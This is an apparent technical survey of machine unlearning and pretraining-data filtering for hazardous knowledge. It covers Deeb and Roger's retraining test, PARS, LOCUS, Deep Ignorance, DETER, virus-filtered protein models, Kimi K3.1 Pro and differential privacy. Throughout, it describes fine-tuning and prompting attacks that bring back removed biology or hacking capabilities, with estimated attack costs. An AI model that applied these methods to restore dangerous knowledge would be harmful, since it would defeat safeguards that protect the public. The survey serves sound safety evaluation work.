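A weight holder can also fine-tune the model, but if the hazardous answers come back, the fine-tuning may have retaught them. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. It uses facts chosen so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest. The developer unlearns all the facts, the attacker retrains the model on four fifths of them, and the tester asks about the remaining fifth. Since the retraining data neither included nor implied those facts, the model can answer correctly only by luck or because the knowledge was still in its weights. The retraining works by undoing a general habit of withholding this kind of answer.

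They applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods including RMU. The facts came from three sources: the years of major 20th-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and WMDP. They had to filter the WMDP questions first, because some relied on the same piece of information and others tested a skill.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method and all three sources, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. This ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had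 survived. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back the facts about historical dates.

They also checked the test on randomly invented birthdays. After retraining, a model with no prior training on the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the retraining was not teaching the answers. They then built a model that hid certain people's birthdays but kept them in its early layers. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and the attack raised it to 83%.

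Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Facts learned by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. Many other evaluations test unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning, so a method that passes them could still fail on real hazardous knowledge.

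A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were gone. The model might still store each fact in a different place, so revealing some would not help to reveal the others. The test is also unsuitable for a general ability such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

### What newer methods have achieved

Some methods are designed to make recovery harder. Deeb and Roger tested one, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's harmful representations to keep fine-tuning from restoring them. After a longer search for effective settings, they recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

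Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains decoders to extract the unwanted answers from the hidden states and trains the model to prevent this. They tested it on news articles by briefly retraining the unlearned model on some of the removed material. The model then scored 26.8 for reproducing the articles word for word, compared with 39.5 for the next best method. It scored 45.3 for answering questions about them, compared with 49.5. These improvements are modest, since the original model had scored 63.7 on the questions. On a set of invented authors, PARS was no more resistant to retraining than NPO.

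They did not test PARS against retraining on WMDP. In both of their tests, the original model had learned the material by fine-tuning, the setting where Deeb and Roger found that some methods look more effective than they are.

LOCUS, the method in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), is closer to the linear erasers described earlier. It compares a model's activations on pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in whether the request is hazardous. It finds the main directions in which the pairs differ, leaves alone any part that the model needs for ordinary tasks, and changes the weights to project out the rest. Further training then weakens other ways the model could reach the same answers.

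Using a single direction left the WMDP score at about 52%, and using eight lowered it to 41%, but increasing the number from 16 to 32 made almost no difference. With Qwen3-8B, the full method reduced the average score over biology, cybersecurity and chemistry from 62.1% to 38.9%, still well above guessing, and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on general tests. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the unwanted answers wrong, reached a similar WMDP score but kept only 87.4% of general performance.

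When Das and Roy retrained the models on hazardous topics, the knowledge returned more slowly after LOCUS than after the other methods. They describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented". Neither LOCUS nor PARS has been evaluated with Deeb and Roger's test, which uses independent facts, so part of the recovery in these experiments could be new learning.

### Watching the weights move back

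Researchers cannot directly see where a large language model stores a fact, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses networks small enough to inspect. Each network has two layers and learned a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed group of variables is a clause, which represents a concept. The first layer's weights show which clauses the network has learned.

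The researchers erased one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trained the network to get the clause wrong. The task-vector method estimated how extra training on the clause would change the weights, then subtracted that change. In distillation, a student network learned to imitate the original using examples without the clause. The researchers then fine-tuned each network and counted it as recovered if it detected at least 80% of the examples that satisfied the erased clause.

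| Erasure method | Median passes to recover, training on the erased clause | Runs that recovered within 60 passes, training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 17 | 0% |

Training the unlearned model only on other clauses often revived the erased one. The same training never produced the clause in the distilled student, which had never learned it. When trained on the clause itself, the unlearned model also needed less training to recover it than the student needed to learn it.

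The weights explain the difference. After gradient ascent or the task-vector edit, they still pointed in almost the same direction as before the erasure, while the student's weights were arranged in a new way. Kodama and colleagues compared the change each edit made with the change during later fine-tuning. Nearly all the movement during fine-tuning lay along the same line as the erasure, with a typical fraction between 0.9 and 1. For a clause with four variables, a random change would average about 0.42. This measure does not show whether the weights moved back along the line or further out, but the return of the erased clause strongly suggests that they moved back.

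The finding could explain why light fine-tuning restores knowledge in large models too. If an edit changes the weights only slightly, training that rebuilds features shared with other concepts may reverse the change. Kodama and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether this happens in models that people use.

### Matching the test to the claim

Each claim about an unlearned model needs its own test, and nearly all of the tests require comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge.

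| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A linear reader of the activations cannot tell whether a text is about virology | A new linear probe on new texts | A constant guess |
| Users cannot get the answers by prompting | Many prompts, including an automated search, with written as well as multiple-choice answers | The same number of tries on a model that never knew the answers |
| The hidden states do not reveal the answers | Several kinds of decoder, trained on some facts and tested on independent ones | The same decoders on a model that never knew the facts |
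| The facts are no longer in the weights | Retraining on some removed facts and testing on independent ones | The original model and one that never knew the facts, after the same retraining |
| Restoring a capability takes as much effort as teaching it | Fine-tuning on the capability and recording how much training it takes | The same training on a model that never had the capability |

As long as a developer keeps the weights private, it can make the claim about prompting without establishing what the weights contain. If it publishes them, a low WMDP score and a failed probe are not enough, and the model needs to pass at least the retraining test. Passing supports the claim that this attack recovered no more than guessing would, which is weaker than the claim that the facts are gone.

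When nobody can split a capability into independent facts, the best available evidence of whether a model still holds it is how much training the model needs to restore it, compared with how much a similar model that never learned it needs to acquire it. The comparison model could be one whose training data left out the hazardous material from the start.

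## Testing a model that never saw the hazardous data

A model trained without the hazardous material is a good comparison for an unlearned model, and a developer can also release it instead of the unlearned one. Leaving data out of pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, is the strongest practical form of removal because the developer doesn't have to find the knowledge in the weights and take it out.

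The data processing inequality explains the advantage. Let Y again be the founding year of the World Health Organization, K the text that the developer keeps, and θ the trained weights. Training computes θ from K and from random choices that have nothing to do with Y, so

I(θ;Y) ≤ I(K;Y).

The weights can't reveal more about the year than the kept text does. If the kept text reveals nothing, no probe, prompt or decoder can get the year out of the weights, however much computing power the attacker has. This argument doesn't apply to unlearning, which starts from weights that already depend on the year.

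In practice, the kept text often reveals something about what was removed. A filter might remove every sentence that gives an organisation's founding year but keep one about its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. The inequality also stops applying once someone gives the model new information. An attacker therefore has four ways to get a withheld answer from a model.

| Route | What happens | Does leaving the data out prevent it? |
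|---|---|---|
| Recovering hidden knowledge | A jailbreak or a little unrelated training brings back what the weights already held | Yes, if the filter caught everything |
| Learning it anew | The attacker fine-tunes the model on the missing material | No, but it can raise the cost |
| Reading it in the prompt | The attacker pastes in the missing text or connects a search tool | No |
| Inferring it | The model combines clues in the text that the developer kept | Only if the filter also removes the clues |

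### Filtering biology out of a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some saw all the text, while others saw a version without material on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for key terms, which another language model had drawn from 24,453 hazard-related papers released with WMDP. It kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91% of the total.
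2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those that looked hazardous.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, so it also removed many harmless biology documents. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

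They also had to fix the test, because a program that always picks the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores in other subjects. However, the unfiltered model scored only just over 50% on the original biology questions, so filtering had much less knowledge to remove than it would in a leading model.

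To look for hidden knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Such articles can't teach virology, so a rising score would mean that the knowledge was already in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, soon failed under the same training. The contrast is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed.

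The harder test was to fine-tune the models on the hazard-related papers themselves. The attack made two passes through the papers, for a total of about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training, which other researchers had usually undone within several hundred steps.

The attack ended at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning the model can withstand. O'Brien and colleagues say that this much fine-tuning "is not a very large amount", and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the data. WMDP was expensive to make even though it is only a proxy, and assembling actual hazardous data would probably take rarer expertise. But nobody yet knows how the quality of an attacker's data affects how fast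 a model learns from it.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Filtering gave almost no protection when the attacker supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, because they could still read and use facts they had not learned in training.

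Circuit breaking did better here because it impaired the models' ability to use such text. Combining it with filtering therefore blocked more kinds of attack than either did alone. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model first and then gave it the abstracts.

It is hard to say how much this matters. Someone who already has the right paper has most of what the model could add, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly. A model might still help a novice who can find the papers but can't understand them. A company that keeps its weights private could even use this weakness by training a model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a database of that material only for trusted users.

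### Training against the missing subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to slow relearning more than filtering alone does, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous data. They removed the most medical documents from a collection of educational web pages until they had cut 20% of the tokens. They then trained a model on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

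Their attacker fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a database of medical papers, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took. The third column shows the result for the filtered model with RMU applied after training.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
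|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler version of it on the largest model. Before the fine-tuning attack, the largest RMU model scored slightly worse than the DETER model on medical questions, but it needed only a fourteenth as many tokens to catch up. A model's score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it will need to catch up.

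The figures for filtering alone are surprising given the results in *Deep Ignorance*. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is too little text to teach much medicine. The attack probably worked so fast partly because the model only had to learn how medical papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation, because the two largest DETER models still scored below the filtered ones on medical questions after a much longer attack. A model's ability to predict PubMed text is convenient to measure, but it can recover well before the model's medical knowledge does.

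A DETER model has also seen the removed documents, because it is trained to predict them badly. Its weights depend on those documents, so the inequality above no longer limits what the weights contain. The slow relearning suggests that the weights contain little hidden medical knowledge, but a developer who uses DETER has to show this by experiment, whereas one who only filters the data can partly argue it from the training recipe.

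### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Some developers of open biological models leave viral data out of training to limit misuse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

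In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 in the family that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average would therefore overstate the filter's effect on predictions for influenza.

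Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. The table gives the computation needed for the model to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting hidden amino acids in one large group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Computation to recover |
|---|---|
| 35 million | less than 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
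| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

Even at 3 billion parameters, this costs only $47 to $79 in rented computing time. Larger models learned more from each step, but filtering had also put them further behind, so they needed more tokens in total. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but they trained each model only once, so the exact trend is uncertain.

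In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens to recover. Each token takes more computation to process in a larger model, so the total computation still rose with size, but much more slowly than in the protein models. How fast the protection that filtering gives grows with model size seems to depend on the subject and on how recovery is measured.

Collecting the data for the protein attack also took no rare expertise, since most viral sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive sequences as well, because their models relied on data from a viral family to predict that family well.

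### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than virology because it relies heavily on ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it began with whatever knowledge K3 already had. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to train it to hack. The company removed security data only from two later stages of training, and it kept the general coding tasks.

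Moonshot then compared the released model with one trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its own choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%.

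Removing the security data therefore left about 48 of the 57 points gained since K3. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. But "trained without cyberattack material" refers to the data used in the last stages of training, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the model can't hack.

### Inferring what the filter removed

General coding data evidently taught Kimi much of what the security data would have. A related worry is that a model could infer a specific missing fact from scattered clues, none of which contains it. Such inference is the closest thing in model training to rebuilding private records from published totals.

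Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested it with hidden cities. They renamed Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on statements about the city's distance and direction from other cities. A typical statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances.

A single distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which point is right. No single statement identifies Paris, but together they do, much as the hospital's counts together revealed who was ill.

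The model was fine-tuned on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, but saw no examples of the test questions. The researchers asked it which city each one was, what country it was in and what people ate there. Without writing out any reasoning, the model answered correctly more often than it would have by giving the same answers for every hidden city. An ordinary model given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt essentially failed, so the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the cities during training.

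Treutlein and colleagues got similar results with other hidden facts. A model trained only on individual coin flips could report how biased the coin was, and one trained only on inputs and outputs could often define the function that connected them. But the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and smaller models did worst on complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

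Later work has found that models make similar inferences about other things. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research by Betley and colleagues in which models that had learned a behaviour from examples could describe it when asked. It also discusses models that learn which sources in their training data are reliable and give those sources more weight.

None of these experiments shows a model inferring hazardous knowledge. Treutlein and colleagues chose their question because of dangerous facts about pathogens, but they tested it only on cities, coins, functions and simple logic puzzles. Their models also trained on thousands of tidy clues about a few unknowns, which made the task easier. In real training data, the clues to a dangerous fact may be few, inconsistent and buried among trillions of other tokens.

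The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models did no better than chance when they rated each answer separately, which is some indirect evidence that, at their size, they inferred few of the missing facts. But the filter had also removed a lot of harmless biology that could have served as clues, and GPT-4's results suggest that more capable models will need fewer clues.

The protein models learned something about viruses from other proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much on viral mutations as unfiltered models did. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on new viral tests from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, although the same training improved the unfiltered model too. Both results come from patterns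 that all proteins share rather than from deducing a specific secret, though an attacker may not care about the difference.

To test for inference, a developer can have experts divide the withheld facts into those that someone could derive from the kept text and those that nobody could, such as the result of an experiment described in a single removed paper, and then test the filtered model on both groups. If the model does well only on the derivable facts, it is probably inferring them, and the filter also has to remove the text that supports the inference. If it does well on the facts that nobody could derive, the filter has probably missed some documents.

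### Stating the cost of reacquisition

An attacker with enough data can teach a filtered model almost anything, so a developer should claim that adding the missing knowledge takes a lot of resources, and say how much. The amount an attacker needs to bring the filtered model up to the level of one that had the data can be measured in tokens, computation, money or expert time.

Ratios alone can mislead. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. The table uses this rule for the two language models and Maiwald and colleagues' figures for the protein model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the price of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The price in the last row is based on the computing costs they assumed for the protein models.

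| Model | What the attack did | Tokens | Computation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Ran to the end of the longest test | 305 million | about 13 exaFLOPs | about $50 |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion | Matched the unfiltered model on viral proteins | up to 1.4 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |
| DETER language model, 1 billion | Matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text | 2.1 million | about 0.01 exaFLOPs | about 4 cents |

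DETER made the attack 20 times as expensive, but the attack still cost less than a postage stamp. DETER may be much more effective in a large model if the trend continues, but Glarou and Jaggi tested nothing above about a billion parameters. These costs also exclude collecting the data, which adds little for viral proteins but could be nearly the whole cost for a dangerous procedure known to few people.

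A successful attack proves that the knowledge can be obtained with the resources the attacker used. A failed attack doesn't prove that those resources are insufficient, because a different learning rate, better documents or a prompt containing the missing text might have succeeded. The developer should therefore report the result along with the data, the number of steps, the settings tried, the skills of the people who ran the attack, and the score that would have counted as recovery.

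An accurate claim about the largest DETER model would be that it needed 2.09 million tokens of PubMed fine-tuning, at the best settings the researchers found, to match an unfiltered model on PubMed text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This claim would not cover pathogens or attackers who put medical text in the prompt. It should also include the date, because computing gets cheaper and the missing documents may become easier to find.

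## What differential privacy can certify about erasure

Most tests of erased embeddings and unlearned models can't rule out attacks that nobody tried. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds against every attack. The guarantee is well suited to protecting one person's record. Engineers can adapt it to a concept such as a chest tube, though this usually makes the result much less useful, and it is poorly suited to hazardous knowledge.

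### Why a useful release cannot protect everyone completely

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it.

An example in Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) shows why this aim fails. Suppose a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an attacker already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little about her height from that fact alone, but can calculate it exactly once the database supplies the average.

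Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that, under mild conditions, for any useful release there is some side information that lets an attacker use the release to learn a secret. A useful release lets readers work out things they couldn't have predicted, so suppose it lets them work out an unpredictable bit u. Let y be a patient's secret bit, and give the attacker the exclusive or of u and y as a hint. The hint alone reveals nothing about y because u is unpredictable, but an attacker who also has the release can compute u and recover y. The full proof uses error correction so that the hint still works when the release contains noise.

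Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. No key can separate the two in a statistical release, since any reader could be the attacker. Dwork and Naor describe their attacker as "arguably contrived" and leave open the possibility of protection. They conclude that any privacy definition has to deal with side information, because the obstacle is the usefulness of the release.

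Erasure has the same limit. In the three-coordinate example, s reveals z to anyone who already holds zs.

Terry Gross's height would be revealed even if she refused to be in the database. Dwork therefore replaced the absolute aim with a relative one, that taking part should hardly change a person's risk.

### The definition and its properties

A randomised algorithm K is differentially private if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

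P(K(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105. An insurer who reads the output would be almost equally likely to refuse that person cover whether or not their record was included.

The definition in the 2006 paper uses only ε. Researchers often add δ because it allows less noise, but δ has to be tiny. An example in lecture slides from OpenDP, a project that develops software for differential privacy, shows why. An office could pick one of its n records at random and publish it in full, and this would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

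To publish a count, an office can add random noise from a two-sided exponential distribution with scale 1/ε. One person changes the count by at most one, and this noise hides a change of that size. At ε = 0.1, the noise changes the count by an average of 10 people, up or down, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but can badly distort the count for a block with 16 residents. Noise of the same scale is enough for every cell of a table that counts each person once, because a person affects only one cell.

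*Differential Privacy*, an introductory chapter by Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), describes three properties that make differential privacy practical. One is immunity to post-processing, which means that nothing computed from the output alone can weaken the guarantee. Linear guardedness lacks this property, since a classifier with four labels can undo the guardedness.

Another property is composition. If an office publishes ten tables, each with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for all ten together is at least as good as ε = 1. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this total to a budget of money, where spending more on one table makes that table more accurate but leaves less for the others. Combining tables defeated earlier protections, but with differential privacy the office doesn't have to foresee how an attacker might combine them.

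Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to c records, but the factor grows to e^(cε). At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.49 for a family of four and 22,026 for a group of 100. Dwork regarded the weaker guarantee for large groups as intended, because statistical databases are meant to teach people about large groups.

### The same kind of bound for a concept

A similar inequality can define erasure. Let X′ be the edited embedding. The edit satisfies the bound with a given ε if, for every set S of possible embeddings,

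P(X′ ∈ S | Z = 1) ≤ e^ε × P(X′ ∈ S | Z = 0),

and the same holds with 1 and 0 exchanged. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, use a bound of this form for a label that marks which pool of data an input came from. For features such as gender, they ask for independence or a limit on mutual information.

By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees X′ multiplies the odds that Z = 1 by the ratio of the two probabilities, so the odds change by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, a reader who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can end at no more than 1.105 to 1, or 52.5%. The table shows the highest estimate a reader could reach for other values of ε. The last column starts from 7%, roughly the share of the X-rays that show a chest tube.

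| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% | 35.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.94% |

The bound applies to anyone who has only the edited embedding, however much computing power they have. At ε = 0.1 with equally common classes, no probe can average more than 52.5% accuracy.

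The three-coordinate example fails this test after LEACE. Let S be the set of points whose two surviving coordinates have a product of +1. The embedding is always in S when z = +1 and never in S when z = −1, so the ratio is infinite and no finite ε satisfies the bound. Releasing s alone gives a ratio of 1, so the bound holds with ε = 0.

This bound is stricter than a limit on mutual information, which is an average. Suppose a release includes the true label for one patient in 100 and is blank for the rest. If the classes are equally common, it carries only 0.01 bits per patient, and the best probe scores 50.5%. But the ratio is infinite because some patients' labels are public. The release could still satisfy a version of the bound with δ = 0.01, which is another reason δ has to be small.

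Xu and Strohmer prove that if the label's two values are equally likely and the mutual information is at most μ (in nats, units of about 1.44 bits), the share of outputs that change the odds by more than a factor of e^ε is at most √(2μ)/tanh(ε/2). The average leak must therefore be extremely small to guarantee much protection for the patients whose outputs reveal the most. With μ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, up to 3% of outputs could still change the odds by more than a factor of 2.7.

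### What it costs to meet the bound

Random noise can lower the ratio. In the three-coordinate example, an engineer could keep s and flip the sign of zs at random with probability f. The product of s and the noisy zs then equals z with probability 1 − f, and the ratio is (1 − f)/f. For ε = 0.1, the engineer has to flip the sign 47.5% of the time, which removes almost all the information in zs but leaves s unchanged.

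This does little damage to the embedding only because the engineer knows which coordinate to disturb. Someone who doesn't know how a 768-number embedding encodes the concept has to hide any difference between any two patients' embeddings. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, two embeddings can differ by up to 1,536 in total. Dwork's method for vectors then calls for noise with scale 1,536/0.1, so the noise in each coordinate would average about 15,000 in magnitude. No detector for collapsed lungs could use the result. Better methods need less noise, but the engineer still has to either know the distribution of the data or destroy most of the useful content.

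The concept bound survives post-processing, but bounds on separate releases don't combine into a bound on the releases together. The coordinate s has a ratio of 1, and so does zs, but the two together have an infinite ratio. Differential privacy guarantees do combine, because they hold for every fixed pair of neighbouring datasets, so the protection comes entirely from noise that the algorithm adds. The concept bound can instead rely on chance variation between patients, here in s, and two releases about the same patient share the same value of s. The bound can therefore also fail against a reader who knows s from elsewhere.

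An eraser fitted on a small file can expose the labels of the people in it. A hospital can use ordinary differential privacy for the narrower purpose of reducing this risk, by adding noise to the averages used for fitting. The noise would limit what the eraser reveals about any one patient's label, but not what the patient's own embedding reveals. Making the attacker's training differentially private wouldn't help either. With enough patients, a hospital could train a tube detector at ε = 0.1 that still found tubes in X-rays of people outside the training data, because differential privacy hides whose X-rays were used for training but still lets the detector learn what a tube looks like.

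### Why the guarantee misses hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge resembles what a tube looks like more than it resembles one patient's record. Suppose 10,000 documents discuss a dangerous fact about a virus, and a developer trains a language model with ε = 0.01 for each document, which is far stricter than anyone has managed for a useful language model. The group bound for all the documents together is

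e^(10,000 × 0.01) = e^100,

or about 3 followed by 43 zeros. A model trained with the documents could be 10⁴³ times as likely to give the dangerous answer as one trained without them, and the guarantee would still hold. This doesn't prove that the model learned the fact, but the guarantee does nothing to rule it out.

The developer could lower ε until the bound for the whole group was small. A bound of 0.1 for a group of 10,000 documents requires ε = 0.00001 per document. The model could then learn hardly anything that depends on 10,000 documents or fewer, including harmless medical knowledge, because the definition applies equally to all documents.

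One can also treat the whole hazardous collection as a single record. Leaving it out then satisfies the definition with ε = 0, as long as the collection did not influence the choice of the other training data. This is data filtering, and it depends on finding the hazardous documents.

The differential privacy guarantee for VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, covers individual training sequences, which are stretches of text of limited length. Sinha and McKenna (2025) introduced VaultGemma as the most capable model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. For a passage that appears in several sequences, the standard group calculation increases both ε and δ. With these values, it guarantees no useful protection once the passage appears in about a dozen sequences.

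Google's technical report found no detectable memorisation in the model. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that Google's test fits the per-record guarantee but probably misses the sequences the model is most likely to have memorised. Text repeated across many sequences is an obvious candidate for memorisation. Neither the guarantee nor the test was meant to show that the model lacks knowledge of a subject.

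### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" to mean removing the effect of listed examples and "unlearning" to mean removing the whole concept. They define untraining with an inequality from differential privacy. For every set of possible weights, the probability that the edited model falls in the set must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability for a model retrained without the listed examples, plus δ. A differentially private training algorithm meets this condition for one deleted record even if the developer does nothing, and for k records the bound weakens to kε. Unlearning requires comparison with a model retrained without any examples of the concept, and differential privacy for single records guarantees almost nothing about that comparison.

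The two goals also need different tests. A membership inference attack tests whether a given document was in the training set. If it fails on the deleted documents, that supports a claim of untraining. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, it is the wrong test for hazardous knowledge, because the model may have learned the same subject from other documents.

Even their wider definition doesn't cover everything people would like to remove. It needs a well-defined set of examples to leave out, but a model can learn an ability such as edge detection from almost any picture. Hacking skill that rests on ordinary programming may be similar, and if so, nobody can say exactly what the comparison model should have been trained on.

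### Certified removal

Differentially private training protects every record in advance, including those that nobody will ask to delete. Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed certified removal as a less demanding alternative that acts only when someone requests deletion. It requires the inequality above to hold between a model after removal and a model retrained without the record.

Their method works for linear models with convex losses. It estimates how the best weights would change without the record, applies that change, and relies on noise added during training to hide the remaining error. Binchi Zhang and colleagues later extended the approach to neural networks.

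Brimhall and colleagues tested the extended method by removing 1,000 pictures from an image classifier. They ran 128 trials at each of several noise levels. In every trial, their attacker distinguished the edited model from a retrained one by measuring how differently each model and the original responded to the deleted pictures. At low noise, the edited model stayed much closer to the original.

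Brimhall and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't contradict the certificate. The usual values of ε and δ are loose enough to allow a visible difference. The attacker also had the original model, whereas the certificate compares only the edited and retrained models.

### Computational unlearning

The strict definition that Brimhall and colleagues use is called computational unlearning, and it works like a game in cryptography:

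1. The attacker chooses a training set and receives a model trained on it.
2. The attacker chooses which records to delete.
3. The developer produces one model with the unlearning method and another by retraining without those records.
4. The attacker receives both in random order and has to say which is which.

A method passes if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than a coin flip. The attacker knows the method and the data, so the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

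In some simple systems, deleting a training example gives exactly the model that retraining without it would have given. A nearest-neighbours classifier is one such system, because it stores its training examples and compares each new input with them.

Neural networks are harder because their training is random, and Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass for models trained this way. The attacker runs the method on the original model and checks which of the two candidates matches its output. If training is deterministic, a method can pass only by reproducing the retrained model exactly. Several published methods, including the certified ones Brimhall and colleagues examined, use no randomness during removal, so they can't pass however they are tuned.

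A developer could add differentially private noise to a model's answers and respond to a deletion request by only drawing fresh noise, leaving the model unchanged. Brimhall and colleagues prove that this passes their test for erasure only if ε is so close to zero that even a very large number of queries reveals nothing. The model would then be useless, because the attacker may ask for the whole training set to be deleted, and the unchanged model would have to be indistinguishable from one that was never trained.

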